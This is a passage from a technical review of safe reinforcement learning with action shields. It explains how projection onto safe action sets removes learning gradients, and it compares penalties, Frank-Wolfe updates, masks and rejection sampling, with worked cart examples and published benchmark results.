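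Losing this signal does no harm if the best safe action is on the boundary. In the earlier two-pump example, where projecting the highest-valued action gave a poor result, the agent proposed $(2,2)$ and the shield reduced it to $(1,2)$. The gradient there is $(10,4)$. The limit applies only to the first pump, so $M$ removes the 10 and keeps the 4. The agent then turns up the second pump until it reaches the best safe action, $(1,4)$.

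The agent loses more of the signal at a corner, where limits meet. Suppose the robot's first motor also has a limit, $a_1\le2$. The two limits meet at $(2,1)$, and the shield maps $(7,5)$ and every proposal close to it to this corner, so $M$ is zero and the agent gets no signal in any direction. In general, each independent constraint that holds the executed action back removes one direction of the signal. Markgraf and colleagues observed this in a navigation example, where safe policy RL moved the action along the boundary until it got stuck at a corner.

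### The cart at speed 7

In task A, where the reward is $-(v-3)^2$ and the limit is 4, a deterministic policy that proposes 7 gets a gradient of zero from both training methods.

- In safe environment RL, a proposal of 7 is on the flat stretch, so $Q^E$ has no slope there.
- In safe policy RL, the critic does have a slope. At speed 4 it is $-2(4-3)=-2$, which correctly indicates that the cart should slow down. But the executed speed doesn't change with the proposal, so $M=0$ and the product is zero.

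The agent keeps proposing 7 and earning −1, although proposing 3 would earn 0. If the agent had started at 3.9, the gradient would have been −1.8 and the agent would have moved to the best speed.

Exploration doesn't necessarily restore the learning signal. Deterministic methods add random noise to their proposals while they collect data, and the noise might occasionally produce a speed of 3. An exact critic would then give speed 3 a value of 0. But the policy update uses only the critic's slope at the policy's own proposal, which is still 7.

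### Why critic errors can help

With exact critics, the two training methods always give a deterministic policy the same gradient. The value of a proposal is the value of the action that the shield executes, $Q^E(s,a)=Q^P(s,\Phi(s,a))$, and the chain rule turns this into

$$\nabla_aQ^E(s,a)=M(s,a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a}Q^P(s,\tilde a).$$

Any difference between safe environment RL and safe policy RL therefore comes from errors in the critics. In safe environment RL, the critic is a neural network that has to learn the flat region from data and usually gets it slightly wrong. Its estimate may slope gently where the true function is flat, and that slope can lead the agent back towards safe actions. In safe policy RL, the program calculates $M$ from the constraints, so a zero remains zero however wrong the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why plain safe environment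 RL often did better than plain safe policy RL in their TD3 experiments, especially on the harder tasks.

The agent can't rely on this help. Suppose the cart's critic is the parabola that best fits the task A rewards at whole-number speeds from 0 to 10. Its slope at 7 is about −0.22, which pushes the proposal down, but only to the parabola's peak near 6.4, where the agent would still earn −1. A more flexible critic might only round off the bend at speed 4, which would help a proposal of 4.2 but not one of 7. More accurate critics give less of this accidental help, so training the critic better could slow the policy's improvement.

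### Conditions for an unbiased gradient

Gros and colleagues worked out when a policy update follows the true gradient of the shielded agent's return. For a deterministic policy, the update must include $M$ and use the critic's slope at the executed action. The critic must estimate values for the projected policy, and the states must come from running the policy with the shield on.

The result also requires that the constraints holding the executed action in place be independent of one another, and that the closest safe action be a strict minimum of the projection problem, with positive curvature in every direction those constraints leave open. The projection has no unique Jacobian when the proposed action is exactly on the boundary, but Gros and colleagues show that such cases have probability zero and don't affect the average.

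Their general formula also covers curved boundaries:

$$M=N\,(N^\top HN)^{-1}N^\top.$$

The columns of $N$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which the executed action can still move, and $H$ accounts for the curvature of the constraints. For flat constraints, $H$ is the identity matrix and $M=NN^\top$, which equals $I-nn^\top$ when there is one constraint. With a curved boundary, the signal along the boundary can shrink too. If the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 5 units from its centre, moving the proposal a small distance parallel to the boundary moves the executed action a fifth as far. The agent therefore loses all of the signal perpendicular to the boundary and four fifths of the signal along it.

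An algorithm that records executed actions but leaves out $M$ generally has a biased gradient. For the robot with two motors, it would apply the full gradient of $(-2,-2)$ to the proposal. The biased update would work better here, because it would bring the proposal back inside the limit and then to the best action. With the pumps, it would keep raising the proposed setting of the first pump, which is already too high. This would not change the executed action in that state, but it could change proposals in other states through the network's shared weights.

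A *stochastic* policy, which draws each proposal at random, needs a different correction. The projection moves all the unsafe draws onto the boundary, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density there. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm doesn't need one:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,\tilde a)\big].$$

In the formula, the log-probability is that of the proposed action, while the *advantage* $A$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, is that of the executed action. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different safe actions. The executed actions then have a density, and its log-gradient equals that of the proposals because the mapping doesn't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The formula follows as the approximation approaches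 the real projection. The same result holds for a predictive filter, as long as the cost it minimises doesn't depend on $\theta$.

This agrees with the earlier finding that PPO should store the proposed action. But an unbiased gradient can still be too small to be useful. If the cart's policy in task A draws speeds from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, only about one draw in 740 is below 4. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is then about −0.002, compared with −8 without the shield. The agent would eventually learn to slow down, but only after a very large number of samples.

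### The same optimum and sometimes the same updates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both training methods have the same best possible value. In both, the policy proposes an action, the projection turns it into a safe one, and the safe action determines the next state and reward. The methods differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or of the environment, so a policy with the same parameters has the same expected return under either method. As in Oh and colleagues' proof, an agent in safe environment RL can also take any safe action by proposing it.

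The theorem doesn't show which method learns better, since agents with continuous actions rarely find the optimal policy. A second result is more practical. It covers stochastic policies whose critic learns the state-value function $V(s)$ instead of a Q-function, as in advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method. These algorithms estimate the advantage from the errors in the critic's predictions:

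$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later errors get. Neither formula contains an action, and the rewards and states are the same wherever the projection is placed. The action appears only in the log-probability, which uses the proposal in both methods. Two agents, one using each method, that start with the same parameters and draw the same samples therefore receive identical updates throughout training, so making the projection differentiable has no benefit in A2C.

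Action aliasing still affects these agents, because all proposed actions that lead to the same executed action have the same expected advantage. The proof doesn't cover SAC or PPO, which also learns a state-value function but modifies the policy gradient further.

### Gradients through a differentiable simulator

Some simulators are themselves differentiable, so a program can calculate exactly how a small change in an action would affect the next state and the reward. The agent then doesn't have to estimate these effects from samples, and it often needs less data. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added shields to this kind of training. For a single step, the chain rule gives

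$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a}=\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial\tilde a}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial s'}{\partial\tilde a}\right)\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}.$$

The terms in brackets are the direct effect of the executed action on the reward and its effect through the next state. The last factor is the Jacobian $M$, so the calculation resembles safe policy RL, except that the simulator does most of what the critic would do. An exact simulator doesn't solve the aliasing problem, because $M$ removes the component perpendicular to the boundary from exact and estimated gradients alike. Walter and colleagues prove that $M$ has full rank when the proposed action is safe and a lower rank when it is unsafe. They warn that an agent can stay stuck indefinitely if the whole gradient is perpendicular to the boundary.

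The program also calculates gradients across several steps, because an early action changes later states and rewards. If an override makes $M$ zero at one step, the proposal at that step gets no signal from any later reward either. Earlier proposals may still get a signal, because the shield's output can depend on the state, which earlier actions affect. Suppose the shield limits the cart's speed to its distance from a wall, $v=\min(u,d)$. When the limit applies, the executed speed is $d$, which depends on earlier actions but not on the current proposal $u$. The gradient can therefore reach the earlier proposals through $d$.

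Walter and colleagues tested this with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which calculates gradients through a limited number of simulated steps and uses a critic to estimate the return from later steps. They trained ten agents per setting on three tasks. The table compares SHAC without a shield to SHAC with plain projection. Returns closer to 0 are better, and the averages exclude runs that failed to converge.

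| Task | Return without shield | Return with projection | Failed runs without shield | Failed runs with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Household energy system | −114,164 | −89,167 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The pendulum has only one action variable, so an override removes the entire gradient. Walter and colleagues attribute the additional failed run to this, though one run out of ten is weak evidence. The successful runs reached the same return but needed about 23,400 steps instead of 12,800.

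The quadrotor results are clearer. Projection made the average return about twice as bad, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Several agents learned very slowly or stalled. Adding a loss term that restores the missing direction brought results level with unshielded training, so the lost gradient probably caused most of the damage. In the energy system, the confidence intervals overlap. SHAC did badly there even without a shield, probably because random noise made its gradients unreliable. Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients may have stabilised training.

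PPO, which treated the projection as part of the environment, improved with the same shield on both balancing tasks. Its average return rose from −596 to −10 on the pendulum and from −1,710 to −402 on the quadrotor. The safe states in these tasks surround the position the agent is trying to hold, so the shield kept PPO exploring near that position. SHAC learned to balance both systems well without a shield, so it had less to gain from one.

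## Penalties and other ways to restore the learning signal

Projection removes any learning signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe action set. The simplest remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Designers can also change the policy update so that it never uses the missing gradient, or replace projection with a rule under which every change to the proposed action changes the executed action.

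### Four kinds of penalty

Let $a$ be the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one. A *constant penalty* turns the reward $r$ into $r-k$ after every override. A *distance penalty* depends on how far the shield moved the action:

$$r'=r-w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

The weight $w$ determines how much the distance counts. Both penalties suit an agent that records its proposed actions and treats the projection as part of the environment.

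They don't help when the projection is the last layer of the policy, because the Jacobian $M$ still removes the perpendicular part of the signal. Markgraf and colleagues compare two remedies that bypass $M$. The first, the *per-sample loss*, leaves the reward alone and adds the squared distance to the loss that trains the policy. The actor then maximises

$$Q^P(s,\tilde a)-w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

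The second is their own proposal, a *penalty critic*. This is a separate network that takes the proposed action as input and estimates the discounted sum of the current and future distance penalties:

$$Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,w\,\lVert a_{t+k}-\tilde a_{t+k}\rVert^2\Big].$$

The actor maximises $Q^P(s,\tilde a)-Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)$. The first term still passes through the projection, but the second depends directly on the proposal.

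The table applies these remedies to the cart in task A, where the reward is $-(v-3)^2$ and the limit is 4. The policy proposes 7, each episode lasts one step, the critics are exact, $k=1$ and $w=0.1$.

| Remedy | What the actor maximises | Value at 7 | Slope at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $r$ | −1 | 0 |
| Constant penalty | $r-k$ after an override | −2 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | $r-w\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$ | −1.9 | −0.6 |
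| Per-sample loss | $Q^P(s,\tilde a)-w\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$ | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Penalty critic | $Q^P(s,\tilde a)-Q^{\text{pen}}(s,a)$ | −1.9 | −0.6 |

Above the limit, the distance penalty changes the flat return of −1 to $-1-0.1(u-4)^2$. At $u=7$, the return is $-1-0.9=-1.9$ and its slope is $-0.2\times(7-4)=-0.6$, so the agent learns to lower its proposal.

With the constant penalty, proposals of 5, 7 and 10 all earn −2. Reward above the limit is lower than before but still flat, with a sudden drop at the limit. A policy that draws its proposals at random can discover this drop if some of them fall below 4, and a neural critic may smooth the drop into a slope. But a deterministic policy with an exact critic learns nothing from a constant penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which agents trained with a distance-based penalty often did better than agents trained with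 a constant penalty or none. They also cite later quadrotor experiments on real hardware that confirmed this.

With several action variables, the distance penalty acts in exactly the direction that projection removes. In the earlier two-motor example, the robot proposed $(5,5)$ and the shield executed $(2,1)$, leaving only the signal $(-0.32,\,0.24)$, which turned the second motor up. A distance penalty with $w=0.1$ adds $-0.2\times(3,4)=(-0.6,-0.8)$. The total is $(-0.92,-0.56)$, which correctly turns both motors down.

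### Reaching the interior of the safe set

The best speed in task A is 3, so a remedy has to move the proposal past the limit of 4 and into the interior of the safe set. The squared-distance penalty alone doesn't do this, because its slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches the limit. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update removes 10% of the remaining distance, so the proposal falls from 7 to 6.7, then to 6.43, and keeps approaching 4 without reaching it. Any small overshoot would be enough, because below 4 the slope of the reward itself would lead the agent to 3.

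In an illustration with one fixed state, Markgraf and colleagues found that the per-sample loss moved the proposal only as far as the boundary, while the distance penalty and the penalty critic both moved it into the interior. They explain that the per-sample loss depends only on the current override, while the other two also include long-term consequences. An agent with a penalty critic can therefore learn to avoid a safe action that leads to a state where overrides are frequent.

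Long-term consequences can't explain every case, because in a one-step task with exact critics all three remedies give the same slope. The critic's errors probably matter too. A critic network smooths the bend in the penalised return, and the smoothed curve can peak inside the safe set. The per-sample loss uses the exact distance, so it has no such errors.

The best-fitting parabola from the earlier cart example shows how this could work. Without a penalty, its peak was near 6.4. Fitting it to the penalised rewards moves the peak to 5.3 with a penalty weight of $w=0.1$, which is still unsafe, and to 3.9 with $w=0.5$, just inside the limit. With $w=2$, the peak is at 3.04, almost the best speed. As the weight grows further, the peak moves towards 2.6, and the penalty makes the cart slower than it should be.

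### How a penalty changes the task

A reward penalty changes what the agent maximises, but the best policy can in principle stay the same. If the shield never changes a safe proposal, the agent can propose the best safe action and incur no penalty, so no policy that incurs penalties can do better than the best safe policy.

This argument assumes that the agent's proposals contain no noise. During training, most agents add noise to their proposals, so an agent that aims for the limit is penalized whenever the noise pushes a proposal past it. Suppose the cart in task B, where the reward is its speed, draws proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a distance penalty of weight 0.1, the best mean is about 4.9. The cart then averages a speed of 3.9, but the shield intervenes on most steps. With a weight of 2, the best mean is about 3.4 and the average speed falls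 to 3.3. If the designer then turns off the noise, the cart trained with the smaller weight drives at the limit of 4 and relies on the shield at every step, while the cart trained with the larger weight drives at 3.4 and earns 0.6 less reward per step than it could at the limit.

The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards and actions and on how close the best policy is to the boundary. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies the squared distance by 10,000, so a designer can't simply copy a weight from one task to another.

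### Penalties and losses compared

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies with TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, and A2C, which trains a stochastic one. They used four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a planar quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles to a goal, and running a household's battery and heat pump. For each setting, they trained seven agents and evaluated each on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms without a shield and kept those hyperparameters throughout. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 instead of tuning the weight.

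The table shows TD3's mean return, where closer to 0 is better. For each remedy, it gives the result with the best weight, shown in brackets.

| Task | Projection in environment | With distance penalty | Differentiable projection | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
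| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

Without a remedy, several runs with differentiable projection failed to converge on the three harder tasks. Both the per-sample loss and the penalty critic largely solved this problem and improved the return on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of the two methods always matched or outperformed the distance penalty in the environment.

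These comparisons favour the remedies, because each remedy's result is the best of four weights, while each plain version's result comes from only one attempt. Even with this advantage, the distance penalty lowered the return on the pendulum and the household energy task. The standard deviations are large, often between 5 and 20.

The penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss on three tasks but worse on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best action lies. In the balancing tasks, the best actions are usually well inside the safe set, and the per-sample loss has trouble reaching them. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocks the direct route, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, where the per-sample loss stops.

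The full results also show how much a badly chosen weight can hurt performance. The next table gives the return for TD3 with a distance penalty, and the average number of interventions per episode in brackets.

| Weight | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Household energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −11.5 (0.01) | −49.4 (194) | −34.2 (84) | −16.1 (17) |
| 0.1 | −13.2 (0.03) | −49.8 (170) | −34.2 (86) | −18.7 (3) |
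| 0.5 | −29.3 (0) | −43.8 (64) | −32.7 (80) | −20.0 (0.4) |
| 1 | −23.3 (0.07) | −43.3 (66) | −39.1 (94) | −23.1 (0) |
| 2 | −45.5 (0) | −42.8 (46) | −48.1 (97) | −20.9 (0) |

On the quadrotor, the penalty worked as intended, improving the return and reducing interventions to a quarter of their previous number. On the household task, it eliminated interventions but lowered the return, a sign of over-caution. The pendulum agents hardly needed the shield even without a penalty, but a penalty weight of 2 made their return four times as bad. Exploration noise would still have triggered penalties during their training.

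On the navigation task, larger penalty weights led to *more* interventions. This was even clearer with A2C, where interventions rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 with a weight of 1 or 2, and the return fell from −19 to −50 and −56 respectively. Markgraf and colleagues say that safety and performance are hard to balance on this task, and that A2C was already doing well without a penalty.

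With A2C, the placement of the projection makes no difference, and adding a distance penalty is equivalent to training a penalty critic. On the quadrotor, the penalty improved A2C's return from −66 to about −50. The largest improvements were on the pendulum, where plain A2C earned −177. There, the penalty earned between −156 and −25, depending heavily on its weight, while the per-sample loss, applied to the mean of the policy, earned between −8 and −7 with every weight. On the quadrotor, however, the per-sample loss earned −59 at best, which was worse than the penalty.

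The distance penalty adds almost no computing time. For TD3, differentiable projection took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long as projection in the environment, with or without a remedy, because the program has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. It was fastest on the navigation task, where the program only has to check whether a point lies in a set, while the other tasks require it to check whether a whole set of possible next states is safe. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer differentiable solvers, including one that Grontas and colleagues published in 2026, to narrow this gap.

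### Updating the policy without the Jacobian

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, avoid the Jacobian by turning the policy update into a regression problem. They use the Frank-Wolfe method, an old optimisation technique that finds improvements without leaving the permitted set. For each state in a batch of recorded steps, their algorithm does the following:

1. It projects the policy's proposal to get a safe action $b$.
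2. It calculates the critic's slope $g$ at $b$.
3. It finds the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of $g$, which means the one with the largest $g^\top c$.
4. It moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $b$ to $c$, which gives a *reference action* $a^*=b+\alpha(c-b)$.
5. It adjusts the policy to reduce the squared error $\lVert\mu_\theta(s)-a^*\rVert^2$.

The reference action is always safe because it lies on a straight line between two actions in a convex safe set. The algorithm treats it as a fixed target and so never differentiates through the projection.

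In task A, a proposal of 7 gives $b=4$ and $g=-2$. Because $g$ is negative, $c$ is the lowest safe speed, 0, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the reference action is 3.6. The policy moves from 7 towards 3.6, which is inside the safe set, so it doesn't stop at the boundary. In task B, the slope at 4 is positive, so $c$ and the reference action are both 4. The agent learns to propose exactly the limit, without any penalty in its reward.

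Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version of this method never makes the policy worse and converges to a point where following the slope gives no further improvement within the safe set. The proof assumes that the Q-function is exact and that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the action. It doesn't cover the neural version, which they tested against three variants of DDPG with five random seeds. The table gives the average return over the last ten evaluations, where higher is better.

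| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection | Projection with penalty | OptLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, five stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Communication network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Two-joint robot arm | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| Simulated running robot | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

The Frank-Wolfe agents earned the most on every task. On the running robot, they proposed a forbidden action at only 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for PPO, SAC and TRPO, an on-policy method related to PPO. On the bike-sharing task, Lin and colleagues found that the gradient was mostly close to zero before the OptLayer projection but never zero after it, which confirms that the projection removed the signal.

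The penalty might have worked better if the critics had been trained on proposed actions. Lin and colleagues explain that both projection baselines trained their critics on executed actions but updated the policy mostly with the critics' slopes at unsafe proposals. Such a critic has to extrapolate to those proposals, and it links each penalty to the executed action on the boundary instead of the proposal that caused it. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) report in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* that later methods combining a penalty with a critic trained on proposals achieved fairly strong returns.

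The main drawback of Frank-Wolfe is computing time, because each training update requires solving several *quadratic programs*, the type of optimisation problem behind most projections. Hung and colleagues describe the resulting training time as substantially higher. The method also needs a convex safe set.

### Rescaling the whole action range

A continuous mask avoids the flat stretch because it compresses the entire action range into the safe set. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three designs that extend this idea from intervals to other convex sets.

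The *ray mask* pulls each proposal towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$\tilde a=c+\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda_{\text{all}}}(a-c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from the centre of the safe set to its edge and to the edge of the full action range, measured in the direction of the proposal. The cart's safe speeds run from 0 to 4, so the centre is 2. For a proposal of 7, the two distances are 2 and 8, and the cart drives at $2+0.25\times5=3.25$. In task A the slope at this proposal is −0.125, and the agent can follow it to a proposal of 6, which drives the cart at the best speed of 3. The agent's final proposal is above the limit of 4 because a proposal of 3 would drive the cart at only 2.25.

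The *generator mask* applies when the safe set is a *zonotope*, a shape made by stretching, tilting or flattening a cube. The policy picks a point $z$ in the cube, and the mask converts it to the action $\tilde a=c+Gz$, where $c$ is the center of the safe set and the matrix $G$ describes its shape.

The *distributional mask* rescales the policy's probabilities as a mask on discrete actions does, with an integral in place of the sum:

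$$\pi_m(\tilde a|s)=\frac{\pi(\tilde a|s)}{\int_{\text{safe}}\pi(a'|s)\,da'}\quad\text{for safe }\tilde a.$$

The program draws from this distribution with a random walk inside the safe set. The correct gradient also includes the gradient of the integral, which is too hard to compute for zonotopes, so Stolz and colleagues treat the integral as a constant. They acknowledge that this biases the update. It is the continuous version of the naive masking mistake that Huang and Ontañón described. The ray mask doesn't have this problem. Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO can use the proposal's log-probability unchanged, whether the designer places the ray mask in the policy or in the environment.

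They trained ten PPO agents per setting and compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with random replacement. The first three tasks require the agent to avoid collisions or keep a quadrotor within a safe region. In the last task, a simulated walking robot must keep its total motor power below a limit, and an unmasked violation ends the episode. The table shows the mean return after training, and its last column gives the computing time on the walking task relative to ordinary PPO.

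| Method | Navigation | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run | about 170 |

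Random replacement did about as well as the masks on both quadrotors, but the masks did clearly better on navigation and on the walking robot. Stolz and colleagues suggest, from the first three tasks, that masks do better than replacement when the safe set is a large enough share of the action range. This share was 70% for navigation and about a quarter for the quadrotors. The walking robot doesn't fit that pattern, since only 8% of its actions are allowed and the masks still earned six to eight times as much as replacement.

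PPO without the power limit did slightly better on the walking task than the ray mask, but almost always exceeded the limit. The generator mask had to control 36 values to produce six motor commands, which probably slowed it down. With 12 values and a smaller safe set, it did better than the ray mask in initial experiments. None of these experiments included projection, so they don't show whether a mask would beat it.

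### Masks and projection with exact gradients

Walter and colleagues compared the ray mask with projection directly, using the differentiable simulators described earlier. They prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, except very close to the centre. The signal towards the centre survives but shrinks, by a factor of four for the cart. They tested three changes to the ray mask:

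- *Regularisation* adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's loss, as the per-sample loss does.
- A *passthrough gradient* replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, so the proposal receives the full slope. In the example above, the cart's slope would be −0.5 instead of −0.125.
- A *hyperbolic* mask uses a curve that changes safe proposals less. A proposal of 3 would drive the cart at 2.92 instead of 2.25. But a proposal of 7 would drive it at 3.97, and the slope there would be only −0.05.

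The passthrough gradient points in the right direction if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, the agent moves to the point on the safe set's boundary that lies between that action and the set's centre, which may not be the best safe action.

With SHAC, the algorithm that uses simulator gradients, none of the ten pendulum runs with the unmodified ray mask got stuck. On the quadrotor, the mask scored −251, about midway between plain projection and unshielded training. Adding regularisation to projection restored its quadrotor results and reduced the number of stuck pendulum runs from two to one. The regularisation weight may have been too small to prevent the remaining failure, since the stuck runs had more interventions than the successful ones. The regularised hyperbolic mask gave the best quadrotor results and had no stuck runs. The passthrough gradient matched unshielded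 training on the quadrotor, but five of its 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck.

In the household energy task, whether the ray mask or projection did better depended on the learning algorithm. With SHAC, the ray mask scored −8,793 and projection scored −89,167. With PPO, projection did better, scoring −2,293 compared with −339,006 for the ray mask. Walter and colleagues think the weaker signal towards the centre slowed PPO down.

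Shielding slowed training in all cases. On the pendulum, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as without a shield, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. The ray mask takes more computation when the program has to calculate the centre of the safe set from constraints on the state. Walter and colleagues also tried an estimate of the centre that takes less computation and leaves safe proposals unchanged. With this estimate, the return on the quadrotor fell from −251 to −432. They conclude that a smooth map seems to matter more for learning than intervening rarely.

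### Drawing again and learned maps

Hung and colleagues' method, ARAM, avoids most of the optimisation problems. When the policy draws a forbidden action, the program discards it and redraws until it gets an allowed one. In its simplest form, this gives the same distribution as the distributional mask but doesn't need the random walk. It requires only a test of whether an action is allowed, so the safe set doesn't have to be convex.

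Redrawing can take a long time if the policy rarely proposes an allowed action. A cart whose proposals have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 would need about 740 draws per step. ARAM therefore also teaches the agent to propose allowed actions. During learning, it treats each rejected action as a step that leaves the agent in the same state and adds a constant penalty $K$. The algorithm, a version of SAC, learns the task reward and this penalty as separate objectives and covers many weightings of them, so the designer doesn't have to choose one in advance. Hung and colleagues show that the modified problem has the same optimal policies as the original.

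However, this penalty is also constant. Every rejected proposal in a state leads back to that state with the same penalty, so with exact critics all rejected proposals have the same value. An agent that starts far from the safe set still has no gradient to follow and depends on occasionally drawing an allowed action or on the critic's errors. The acceptance rate still became high in Hung and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, communication networks and bike sharing. They report that ARAM learned faster than earlier methods and took the least time to choose an action. It also needed fewer quadratic programs than the other methods, mostly by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

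*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) points out that the distributional mask's random walk, besides the computation it requires, doesn't work with the *reparameterization trick*. SAC normally uses this trick to calculate how an action would change with the policy, by writing each random action as a smooth function of the policy's output and independent noise.

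A learned map is another alternative to projection. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy outputs a point in an abstract space, and a separate trained function converts it into an allowed action. This is meant to let the agent explore the safe set evenly instead of clustering near its edge. Training the map takes extra work, and Hung and colleagues note that FlowPG, an earlier method of this kind, needs a separate round of training before the agent can start to learn.

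## Operating at the boundary and rapid switching

An agent with a good learning signal can still end up at the edge of what its shield allows, because the reward is often highest there. Some shields also make the system shake when the agent reaches that edge.

### Why agents settle at the limit

In task B, the cart's reward is its speed, so keeping any margin below the cap of 4 lowers its reward. All proposals from 4 to 10 are equally good without a penalty. A distance penalty makes exactly 4 the best proposal for an agent without noise, so it stops the agent from proposing more than 4 but doesn't create a margin. Limits on position work the same way, since a robot that gets more reward the closer it is to a wall will stop as close as the shield allows.

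If a shield caps a cart's action at 4, a cart that proposes 4 and a cart that proposes 10 both operate at the limit, but the shield overrides only the second, at every step. The intervention rate therefore measures how often an agent tries to exceed the limit, and it can be zero for an agent that always operates at the limit.

An agent that has to keep exploring earns more by proposing actions beyond the shield's limit, because the shield then removes most of the exploration noise. Suppose the shield caps the cart's speed at 4, there is no penalty for triggering it, and the cart draws its proposed speeds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a mean of 4, the shield cuts half of the proposals back to 4 and the rest fall below it, so the average speed is 3.6. With a mean of 6, the shield intervenes on 98% of steps and the average speed is 3.99.

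A designer who wants a margin has to build it into the reward or the shield, for example by lowering the cap to 3.5.

### How often trained agents need the shield

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets near a moving person. Whenever their shield can't verify the next movement, it stops the arm. PPO agents with this shield did the task well but triggered the failsafe controller on 2.5% of steps, and on up to 7.5% early in training.

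A fixed penalty was hard to tune. On a navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention left the intervention rate unchanged, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to avoid the shield above all else and drastically reduced its reward.

Thumm and colleagues therefore added a second check. Each action lasts several shield steps, but the shield verifies only one step at a time, so it can let an action begin and then stop the arm halfway through. The new check simulates the whole action followed by a stop. If a collision is possible, the program either tries random actions until one passes (*proactive replacement*) or aims for a nearby point the arm can reach safely (*proactive projection*). Both methods cut failsafe interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with no loss of reward for replacement and a slight loss for projection. However, the 0.25% doesn't include actions changed by the second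 check, so the agent may have kept proposing unsafe actions just as often.

On four navigation tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, proactive projection again greatly reduced failsafe interventions. Replacement helped less, because the random search often found no safe action.

The type of substitute action also affects how often the shield overrides the agent. In the quadrotor benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, SAC agents needed about ten times as many overrides with projection as with random replacement. Projection substitutes a safe action close to the one the agent chose, so choosing an action past the limit reduces the agent's reward very little. The lost learning signal may also contribute, and the benchmark doesn't show which effect matters more.

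Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, set up a conflict between the task and the shield. Their agent balances a pole on a cart and has to hold the cart at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. A backup controller takes over when the safety margin gets too small, and it always steers the cart towards 0. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's error rose sharply. Cao and colleagues suspect that the critic was extrapolating badly and no longer gave the policy a useful signal. With a smoother shield, agents with the same targets relied on the backup less and less, so the targets probably didn't require so many overrides.

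They also varied the margin at which the backup takes over. A larger margin made the system more cautious, and a smaller one allowed more aggressive exploration but led to more violations.

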